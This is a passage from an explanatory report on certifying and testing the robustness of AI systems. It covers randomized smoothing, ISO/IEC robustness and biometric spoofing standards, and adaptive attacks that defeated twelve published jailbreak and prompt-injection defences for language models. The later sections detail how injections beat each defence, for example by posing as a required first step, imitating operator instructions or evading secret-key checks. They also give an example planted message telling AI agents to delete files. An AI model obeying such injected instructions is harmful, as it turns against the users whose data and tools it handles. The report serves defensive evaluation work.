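The ImageNet figures come from only 500 photographs, so they could be off by about four percentage points either way. They were impressive at the time because no other method could certify anything on ImageNet. But the radii are small. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change a thousand pixels by 8 steps on the 255-step scale, or a single pixel by the full range. RobustBench allows a change of 4/255 to every colour value of an ImageNet picture, which for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is an ℓ2 total of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding total is 1.74, and certified accuracy has already fallen to 14% at a radius of 1.5.

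Later work has mostly tried to reduce the accuracy lost to noise. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, an image generator trained to remove noise cleans each copy before it reaches the classifier, so the developer can use a strong existing classifier without training it on noisy pictures. The version for ImageNet in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy, well above the 67% in the table. However, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the cleaned copies differ from the pictures the classifier learned from, and differ more as the noise increases. They trained the classifier on the noise that confused it most, and report significantly higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

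Using a single noise level also involves a trade-off, because light noise can't certify large radii and heavy noise reduces accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses three levels on CIFAR-10: 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It also applies smoothing to an ImageNet system far beyond the size limits of formal verification, with a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier.

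The most striking recent figures need more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2% between the same radii. These are ℓ1 radii, which limit the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An ℓ1 limit always allows less than an ℓ2 limit of the same size, so the figures don't belong in the table above. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each picture. Real networks are only roughly linear, so a regulator would have to check whether the proof accounts for the difference. If it doesn't, the result is an estimate that a better attack could lower.

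### Certificates for language models

Text has no obvious counterpart to the radius, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. For text classifiers, researchers have defined the allowed changes as word substitutions. Tamponi and colleagues mention work that gives each text a "maximal safe radius", within which substitutions leave the prediction unchanged.

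Certificates for chatbots also exist, but they cover only narrow sets of attacks. A 2023 method called erase-and-check strengthens a filter that detects harmful requests. One version runs the filter on the user's prompt and then on shortened copies, with the last word removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a fixed number, such as twenty. If the filter flags any of them, the system blocks the prompt. If an attacker adds up to twenty words of gibberish to the end of a request that the filter recognises, one of the shortened copies will be the original request, so the filter will flag it whatever the gibberish is.

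The proof is sound, but it doesn't help against a user who rephrases. The reader who wanted to know the murderer's name, and asked for a classroom quiz instead, wrote a new request, and deleting words from it can't recover the original. The guarantee also applies only to requests that the filter recognises in their plain form, and it covers the filter's verdict but not what the model writes. A certificate against jailbreaks in general would need to cover every way of asking for the same thing, and nobody knows how to define that set.

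### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives background on existing assessment methods. Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic. It lists performance measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of the system's selections that are correct) and recall (the share of the items the system should select that it does select), but users have to decide which one matters. Tamponi and colleagues say that a video filter for children, for example, should have high precision even if it leaves out some harmless videos, while a shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms to get high recall.

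In Part 2, which covers formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023) describe solvers, abstract interpretation (the family that includes interval bounds), reachability analysis and model checking. Applying one of these methods gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The official scope covers how to select, apply and manage the methods, but not how large a set of input changes a network must withstand. A manufacturer could therefore follow Part 2 and produce a valid proof of robustness to only a tiny change in each pixel.

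Part 3 deals with statistical methods. ISO/IEC issued a full draft in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) and had listed the text at the final-draft stage by June 2026, so details may have changed. The draft covers a network's life from first design to retirement. At the start, the organisation must specify what it wants the network to withstand, how it will measure this and what thresholds will apply. It must then test against each threshold, check again at intervals that depend on the risk, and document the results.

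The draft describes five kinds of assessment:

- comparing performance under normal and difficult conditions
- applying a chosen disturbance, such as typing errors, and counting how often the system fails
- estimating the smallest change that would alter the network's answer
- estimating the probability of a rare failure
- measuring how sharply the network's output surface curves

For the third and the fifth, the draft warns users to treat the result as a way to compare networks, not as an absolute measure. The smallest-change method only estimates the lower bound that a certificate would prove.

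For the other three, the organisation sets a threshold in advance, based on the task, the setting and good practice, and the system counts as robust if it stays within that threshold. The draft gives no figures. Suppose two firms sell the same road-sign classifier, and its accuracy drops from 95% to 60% under attack. The classifier would count as robust at a firm that had set a maximum drop of 40 points, but not at one that had set 20. Both firms would have to justify their choice in the documentation, so an auditor could object to the 40, but the draft doesn't specify what the figure should be. This is in effect a process requirement because the организation chooses the number, even though it has the acceptance criterion and clear pass or fail of a performance requirement.

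One clause, two sentences long, covers adversarial robustness. It suggests measuring how often the network errs when inputs change by up to a fixed maximum, and lists the one-step fast gradient sign method and PGD among the possible attacks. It doesn't specify the number of steps or random starts, or call for an attack designed for the particular defence. Results on the digit network of Mądry and colleagues differed by about six points between a one-step attack and their strongest one, and a manufacturer could report either figure under this clause. This is surprisingly little guidance given the failures that Athalye, Tramèr and their co-authors found.

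Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 standards for *D5.4*, a review for the EU-funded GuardAI project, and chose Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 for close study. They list both as optional and not harmonised under the EU AI Act, although Tamponi and colleagues call Part 1 harmonised. If the review is right, following either part gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. European bodies are drafting separate standards for the Act.

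### Should a law require certificates?

Certified accuracy has the properties that regulators like in a crash test. A law could require, for example, that a classifier reach 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Any competent laboratory could check the figure without having to anticipate future attacks. Defences that only hide the gradient would not raise it, because the proof doesn't depend on whether an attack can find an adversarial example. The figure would also stay valid for as long as the product stayed the same. Even moving a network to a different chip can change its arithmetic, and the draft of Part 3 requires any assessment of such a move to take this into account.

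Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can nevertheless give users a false sense of security. A certificate shows that the answer stays the same for pictures close to the one the system received, but not that the answer is right or that nobody had altered the picture beforehand. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer three times out of four. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies that answer for every picture at a radius of about 0.34, including those it gets wrong. They add that attackers can use published radii to see where not to search, so only trusted people should have access to the radii.

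This is a strong argument against using certificates as an alarm on live inputs, but a much weaker one against using them to set a pass mark. A test laboratory knows the right answers and counts a picture only if the classifier labels it correctly, so the classifier that ignores its input would score badly. The laboratory could also keep the individual radii secret.

The choice of the certified set is a more serious problem for a legal requirement. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted picture. A road sign that an attacker has painted over or knocked down is even further outside the certified set. An attacker can also do some harm inside the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues note that a small change can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier keeps abstaining. At a border gate, that might cause a long queue.

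A mandatory radius would also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, as adversarial training does. In the 2019 results for ImageNet, raising the radius from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered this accuracy from 67% to 44%, though later methods probably lose less.

Certificates make more sense where something outside the network limits what an attacker can change. For example, a small network might control a valve using a few temperature and pressure readings. If separate hardware rejects readings outside a known range, formal verification may be able to cover every input an attacker could supply, and lawmakers could reasonably require the proof. No such limit applies to what an attacker can show a street camera or type into a chatbot.

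## Face recognition: a spoofing standard with a pass mark

The biometrics industry has numerical pass marks for face recognition, even though mathematical proofs can't cover everything a person might hold up to the camera. Laboratories make a set of fakes, such as printed photographs and paper masks, and count how often a product accepts them.

Specialists call the use of such a fake a presentation attack. The attacker might print a photograph from the victim's social media account, play a video of the victim on a tablet, or wear a mask. Face matching doesn't prevent this, because a good photograph of the victim looks like the victim. Vendors therefore add a detector, usually a trained neural network, to check whether a live person is in front of the camera.

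ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the third part of the ISO/IEC 30107 series, sets out how to test these detectors and report the results. It covers only attacks at the camera or other sensor, not the security of the whole system.

### Errors on attackers and errors on users

The standard has separate error rates for attacks and for genuine users. For attacks with artefact type k, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is

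$$\mathrm{APCER}_k = \frac{\text{attacks with type } k \text{ that the detector takes for a live person}}{\text{all attacks with type } k}.$$

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom the detector classifies as attackers. Neither rate alone is enough to judge a detector. One that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero but a BPCER of 100%, and a vendor can lower either rate by moving the detector's threshold, which raises the other. A laboratory therefore has to measure both at the same threshold.

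These two rates describe only the detector. To get into somebody's account, a mask must both seem alive and match the victim's face. A test of the whole system measures how often an attack gets past both checks, which is called the impostor attack presentation accept rate.

Face recognition also has a false accept rate, which measures how often the system mistakes one person for another when nobody is trying to deceive it. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that certifies products for logging in without passwords. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) allow fewer than one such error in 10,000 at the strictest levels. The alliance adds that this figure gives no information about a dedicated attack. A system could meet this limit and still accept a printed photograph every time.

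### One rate for each type of artefact

The standard groups artefacts into "species". All the artefacts of one species come from the same production method and differ only in whose face they show. Suppose a laboratory tests three species on a product, with these invented results:

| Artefact | Attempts | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Photograph on a phone screen | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
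| Paper mask | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| All three together | 450 | 17 | 3.8% |

The overall rate of 3.8% understates the risk, because attackers would not choose an artefact at random. Someone who knows these results will make a paper mask and succeed 10% of the time.

The tester can also lower the average without any change to the product. The FIDO Alliance treats each make and model of printer as a separate species, so a laboratory could add seven more kinds of printed photograph, each with 150 failed attempts. The overall rate would drop to 17 in 1,500, or 1.1%, but the mask would still fool the product as often as before.

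### Where the pass marks come from

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the measures, and certification schemes add the pass marks. The FIDO Alliance sorts attacks into three levels of difficulty. A layperson can mount a Level A attack in less than a day with ordinary equipment, for example by printing a photograph. Level B attacks, which include paper masks, take up to a week and some skill, or need a source that is harder to get, such as a video of the victim. Level C attacks, which include silicone masks and 3D-printed faces, take experts longer than a week.

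An accredited laboratory picks six species of artefact from Level A and eight from Level B, but none from Level C, which isn't part of the test. It recruits 15 volunteers and makes one artefact of each species for each volunteer, 210 in all. It then presents every artefact ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 altogether.

The pass mark depends on the use. If a product compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, no species may succeed in more than 7% of attempts, and all species together may succeed in no more than 4%. The product in the invented example would meet the overall limit but fail on the paper mask. For the biometric part of a login device, the limit for each species is 15% at the lower levels of certification and 7% at the higher ones, with no overall limit.

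iBeta, an American testing laboratory, had a stricter-looking rule in *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (iBeta, 2022). Its Level 2 test of a detector used five species and 750 presentations, and at most 1% could succeed. The laboratory could spend up to $300 on materials for each species, and typical artefacts were silicone, latex or resin masks. The FIDO Alliance puts silicone masks in Level C, so a product could pass its test without ever facing one. Neither 1% nor 7% tells a buyer which certificate is harder to get, because the two tests assume different attackers.

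A limit of 7% is also weaker than it sounds. The laboratory presents each of 15 volunteers' artefacts ten times, and the limit allows ten successes in those 150 attempts. A product would therefore pass if it accepted one volunteer's mask every time and rejected the other fourteen every time. The separate rates for each species show which type of artefact fools the product most often, but each rate still averages over people, and some faces may be much easier to fake than others.

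Attackers also get more than one try. Products that check selfies must stop after five tries, but the laboratory normally switches this limit off during the test. If each try had a 7% chance of success and the tries were independent, an attacker with five tries would have about a 30% chance of getting in (1 − 0.93⁵). Real tries with the same mask are probably not independent, so the chance could be well below 30% for most victims and close to 100% for a few.

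The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit, because results vary between tests and a vendor could fail by bad luck, and at least some vendors do. *FIDO Certified Products*, the alliance's public register, lists a face-verification product from the company iProov with an attack rate of 0.00%. One success in 2,100 would have been listed as 0.05%, so apparently none of the artefacts worked. The entry also gives the software version, the laboratory, the version of the requirements and an expiry date in January 2028, so a buyer knows exactly which product the figure describes and which edition of the rules it met. Most robustness claims for AI systems provide less information than this.

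The order of moves is less realistic because the attacker commits first. The laboratory must give the vendor its recipes and materials well before the test, so the vendor can train its detector on the same kinds of fake. The rules partly make up for this by requiring four of the eight Level B species to suit the technology under test. ISO/IEC also recommend that testers work iteratively to find artefacts that succeed. Still, the published test is closer to a static attack than an adaptive one, and a clean result mainly shows that the product can handle the fakes on the list.

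### Rating an attack by effort

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are an older international framework for evaluating how well products such as smartcards withstand attacks. When evaluators find an attack that works, they give it points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment that the attack required. The total is the attack potential, which expresses how capable an attacker would need to be. ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* applies this framework to presentation attacks.

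The FIDO Alliance uses a simplified version with three levels. It also considers how hard it is to obtain the victim's photograph or fingerprint. It drops two of the usual factors, knowledge of the product and access to it, because it assumes that the knowledge is public and that anyone can buy a sample. The first assumption matches Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should be secure even if attackers know how it works.

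ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) contains a full points scale for rating attacks that bypass the camera. It is the first working draft of a standard. Evaluators score each attack twice, once for the effort of discovering it and once for the effort of repeating it against a real target. A total of 10 to 19 points makes an attack "basic", 20 to 29 "enhanced basic", 30 to 39 "moderate" and 40 or more "high". Each band corresponds to one or two of the Common Criteria's levels of vulnerability analysis. The weights are adapted from a method for smartcards and may change.

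At the "substantial" evaluation level, a product has to withstand attacks worth up to 39 points. A successful attack worth 41 points doesn't count against it. A certificate would therefore mean to a buyer that evaluators worked for about 25 days, tried at least ten kinds of fake and two ways of injecting them, and found no repeatable attack below 40 points. This specifies the attacker's resources, a part of the threat model that most tests of AI systems leave out, though researchers have also begun to measure jailbreaks of language models by effort.

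An attack's points can fall without any change to the product. Here is an invented attack before and after somebody publishes a tool that automates most of it. The weights for time and expertise come from the draft, and the 14 points for all other factors are an assumption.

| What the attacker needs | Before | Points | After | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to discover the attack | Over 25 days | 10 | Under a day | 1 |
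| Expertise to discover it | Several kinds of expert | 7 | Proficient | 2 |
| Time to repeat it | Under 7 days | 6 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise to repeat it | Expert | 4 | Proficient | 2 |
| Everything else | | 14 | | 14 |
| Total | | 41 | | 22 |

The product could have passed at the substantial level before the tool came out, but would fail afterwards because evaluators would have to count the attack. Such a certificate therefore needs a date as well as a level. ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft that an attack's level can change over time, and the FIDO Alliance expects to move attacks between its levels as knowledge of them spreads.

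### False video behind the camera

In the tests with photographs and masks, the attacker stands in front of the camera. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), deals with an attacker who replaces the camera's data before the software analyses the face. For example, someone opening a bank account in another person's name could send the bank a deepfake video instead of the webcam's picture. A detector that looks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen won't find either.

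The first part of ISO/IEC 30107 describes nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, but the series covers only the first, the sensor. A product can thus have a presentation attack rate of 0.00% and no protection against injected video. Better detection of masks and screens may even make injection more common. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, detectors now recognise screens so well that attackers have a reason to bypass the camera.

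The FIDO Alliance mentions some defences, such as projecting coloured lights onto the user's face in a random order, which an attacker would find hard to fake on the spot. But it sets no pass mark for them. The certification requires a system to meet a performance standard against masks, but for injected video the vendor must document its protections and the laboratory checks the documentation. The alliance says future versions may add penetration testing, in which the laboratory would try to break in.

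Good evidence on how fast injection attacks are growing is hard to find. CEN names the French, German and Spanish security agencies, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the standards institute ETSI as bodies that have identified such attacks as feasible, but gives no counts. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites a forecast of more than four billion attacks by 2028. That forecast comes from a market report and buyer's guide that Biometric Update co-published, so it is weak support for a regulation. The better argument is that injection attacks are easier to scale. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics told Biometric Update that presentation attacks are mostly manual, but an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat it in volume.

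CEN published the first formal response, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. It is initially valid for three years, after which it may become a full European standard. Its rating method uses the Common Criteria factors and adds the degree of scrutiny that the attacker faces. The ISO/IEC draft builds on CEN/TS 18099, and ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft in June 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post, gives 2027 as the draft's planned publication date. Biometric Update reports that an ETSI standard for remote identity checks already requires tests against injection.

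The ISO/IEC draft has no equivalent of the 7% limit. Once an attack gets past the system, the evaluator treats it as a discovered vulnerability, and after reproducing it, as an exploitable one, so hundreds of attempts aren't necessary. The draft still checks how often a product wrongly rejects genuine users, and suggests, for example, that a rate above 15% should rule out a positive result. At the lowest level, however, no attacks are required, because developers may assess their own products and declare that they conform.

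### Why a pass mark was possible

Face verification is a narrow task. The system has to decide whether a live person is in front of the camera and whether he is who he claims to be. The laboratory always knows the right answer because it made the fakes itself, whereas testers of chatbots have to argue about whether an output was harmful.

It also helps that presentation attacks are physical. The attacker needs a separate mask for each victim and has to hold it in front of a camera, and the system may lock him out after five tries. An attack that works only a few per cent of the time therefore takes real effort. Injection attacks take much less, which is a good reason for the ISO/IEC draft to rate them by effort instead of success rate.

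Finally, the FIDO Alliance can revise its list of artefacts and its limits. A draft from January 2018 allowed most species a success rate of up to 20%, and a few up to 50%. The alliance lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, then in 2021 added a less strict tier with a 15% limit and raised the number of Level B species from six to eight. In 2023 it added deepfake videos played on a screen. The cheapest kind, which animates a single photograph, now counts as Level A, the same as a printout. Changes every year or two are probably fast enough for masks and printers. But users can write a new jailbreak for a chatbot in an afternoon, so a list of jailbreaks revised every year or two would consist largely of attacks that developers had already blocked.

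## Twelve language-model defences retested by adaptive attackers

Developers of language-model defences have mostly tested them on lists of this sort, made up of jailbreaks and prompt injections that worked on earlier models. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks got past all twelve, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team presented the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference.

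### The defences and the attackers

The twelve defences work in four ways.

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds a passage that an optimiser has tuned against known jailbreaks.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) adjust the model's parameters on examples of attacks.
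- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate classifiers that inspect the text going into or out of the model and block whatever they classify as unsafe.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and gets back either the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or just the finished text.

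All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the most promising ones to decide what to propose next. PGD does much the same with pictures, using the gradient to choose each change. Gradients work poorly for text because a word can't be changed by 1%, and a small change of wording can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known gradient method for text tries 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, 256,000 in all, to find one short string. The team used this method only against RPO and recommends the other three kinds of attack.

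In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training wrote candidate attacks, and the team kept retraining it on their scores. The model could read the methods section of the defence's paper and had five tries in each of 32 sessions per example. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the best earlier attempts while another model graded the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The last attack was a contest with more than 500 human participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the system's actions live, but nobody told them which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

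The team tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and a calendar. The agent does office tasks in a simulated workplace, and the attacker plants instructions in the messages and files the agent reads. AgentDojo includes fixed attacks, so a tester can compare fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence. The table shows the results for the seven defences the team added to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model.

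| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
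| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues also report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defences, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, and fixed attacks succeeded only 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack.

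### Why each kind failed

Prompting defences stress the user's task to keep the model focused on it. One common type of successful injection presented the attacker's demand as a step the agent had to complete first, so focusing the model on the user's task could also lead it to comply. The same types of attack worked with and without these defences. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Against the jailbreak defence RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient method 96%.

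The training defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tried against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ, often by imitating the format of the operator's own instructions. All three defences were trained on attacks that were weak or that their developers had prepared in advance. Adversarial training has worked much better for image classifiers, where the developer runs a new attack on the current network at every training step.

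Adding stronger attacks to the training data may not be enough. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes an experiment in which an attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, generated new examples for a small defended model. The attacking model soon found an attack that worked and kept producing variations, mostly on two templates. After the defended model was trained on these examples, a family of attacks it hadn't seen succeeded 30.7% of the time instead of 25.7%.

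An attacker can search for inputs that a filter misclassifies, as with any other classifier. Here the search program received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could measure whether a rewrite was closer to passing. Many of the texts that got through looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine ones. Protect AI and PIGuard already block too much, since the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with either filter. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

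Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it, and the system rejects the text. The inventors had reported that almost no attacks got past this check. The reinforcement-learning attack evaded it by finding wording that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

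MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise the tools' output. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from that output. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the real run. When the search program was given information about how the defence worked, it searched for injections that did not trigger the action in the summary run, and succeeded 95% of the time. A tester following Kerckhoffs's principle would have assumed from the start that the attacker knew how the defence worked.

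### Does a broken defence still raise the cost?

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break each defence, and say they did not study how hard it was. They followed each original paper's test procedure, so a defence that failed 90% of the time isn't necessarily better than one that failed 98% of the time on different tasks. They ran the search attack only once per scenario, although results varied a lot between runs, and more runs would probably have raised its success rate. The reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes found texts that got high automatic scores without achieving anything, so the team checked the attacks by hand.

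A company that sells one of these defences could accept all of this and reply that its product only has to make attacks harder, just as people buy locks that burglars can pick. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they think filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

The query counts in the table give a rough measure of how much the defences slowed the attacker. On Gemini, the attacker needed one extra query against the two prompting defences. PIGuard slowed the attacker most, raising the median from 13 queries to 46 and blocking the attack in 29% of scenarios, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. The medians leave out scenarios where the attacker's search failed, so they understate the extra effort somewhat. Even so, the choice of model seems to matter more than most of the added defences. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence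 needed a median of 58 queries to attack, withstood the search in 25% of scenarios and completed 72% of ordinary tasks. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without the defences, so a buyer could not have used it to compare them on that model.

MELON did better in the contest. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without it and 0.4% with it. But these rates depend heavily on who was submitting. With PromptGuard installed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, and it's hard to see how a filter could make attacks easier. The contest is better evidence of what a group of people can eventually do. Contestants and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

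An extra thirty or forty queries matter more if someone notices the failed ones. In a prompt injection, the attacker can often buy his own account with the same product, practise there, and send the victim only the version that works. He has to search only once, while his gain grows with the number of victims. The extra queries are a bigger obstacle where the attacker has to experiment on the victim's own system, or where the provider bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, as can be the case with jailbreaks. For the prompt-injection defences in the table, the extra queries seem too few to deter anyone with a serious motive.

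### The gap between fixed and adaptive results

Later studies measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks more directly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the most successful attack of each kind on each of seven defences, using two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher.

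The choice of cases could explain part of the rise. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable there. Success rates averaged over all attacks help to check this. On Qwen3-4B with no defence, the rate was 33.3% for fixed attacks and 32.1% for adaptive ones, so changing the attacks and the cases together made almost no difference. With PIGuard, the rate rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, so the filter no longer gave any benefit. With MetaSecAlign, it rose from 3.5% to 12.5%, which is still below the rate with no defence.

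According to the paper, these defences fail because they check whether a text looks or behaves like a known injection. The attacker writes that text and can change how it looks, but he can't change the user's request. The paper therefore proposes training the model to check whether each action follows from the request. In the inventors' own tests of this method on Qwen3-4B, the strongest of six adaptive attacks succeeded in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). In some of these cases, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but still carried it out. The low figure is promising, but the twelve defences also had low figures in their inventors' tests, before adaptive attackers retested them.

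Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, compared first attempts with repeated ones. Their benchmark, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives an attacking model up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees how the defending model responded in each round, while the defender starts every round afresh. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 battles. In the first round, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded 7.9% of the time against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. The abstract on the conference website gives a slightly higher range, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

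Fifteen tries would help an attacker even if it learned nothing from them. If a model failed on 1% of tries and the tries were independent, it would fail at least once in about 14% of battles (1 − 0.99¹⁵). So the comparison between one round and fifteen doesn't show that adapting helps, but a smaller experiment does. With the same 15 tries, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles, and one that couldn't see them won none.

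Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs. The sequences worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on a different one. This supports the point about cost, since attackers can reuse what they find, at least on the same model.

In another experiment, a paragraph was added to the defending model's prompt instructing it to prefer its original task when later text contradicted it. This cut the attackers' success rate from 40.7% to 25.9% over six scenarios. In one scenario, where the attacker claimed false authority, the rate fell from 13 in 45 to zero, but in another, where the model had to keep a password secret, it stayed at 18 in 45. So a prompt can fix a particular weakness, at least against an attacker with 15 tries. Models also have different weaknesses. In a larger repeat of these two scenarios, Opus gave away the password in 30 of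 60 battles and Gemini in 3. Gemini accepted the false authority in 26 of 60 and Opus in none, so a pass mark based on the average would hide both problems.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, claim robustness only against static attacks. Their training method cut the success rate of these attacks on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% for one Gemma model. They also tried a program that adapts its attacks, but for most combinations of model and defence it never earned any reward and so had nothing to learn from. They could have reported a 0% success rate for these runs, but did not report them as a result because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

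Dhouib and colleagues also show why a low attack success rate isn't enough, even against fixed attacks. They trained a Nemotron model with a rival method, SecAlign++, and then doubled the training length. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of simple programming fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. A standard that set only a maximum attack success rate would favour the longer training.

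### Restricting what an agent can do

In the prompt-injection defences described so far, the model that chooses the agent's next action also reads whatever outside text gets through. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, gives these two jobs to separate models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with an agent that must find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

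1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the messages in the channel. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the second step, it passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before every use of a tool, it checks these labels against security policies.

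Suppose an attacker has posted a message telling AI systems to delete the user's files. The program contains no step that deletes anything, and the model that wrote it never receives the message, so rewording the message won't get the files deleted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* The agent can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text may affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new branch.

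The attacker can still corrupt the data. He might get the quarantined model to return his own address as Bob's, and the interpreter would then send him the message. A policy could forbid sending messages to any address from an untrusted source, but in this example it would also block Bob's real address, because that came from the same source. Somebody has to write the policies and decide such cases. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL checks each tool use separately while the program runs, so it can't easily enforce a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". Their extension checks the whole program before it starts, but it also rejects some safe programs.

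CaMeL's guarantee does not cover some attacks. If the owner of a recipe page plants an advertisement for saucepans, the quarantined model may include it in the summary, because doing so requires no forbidden action. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it does not prevent jailbreaks.

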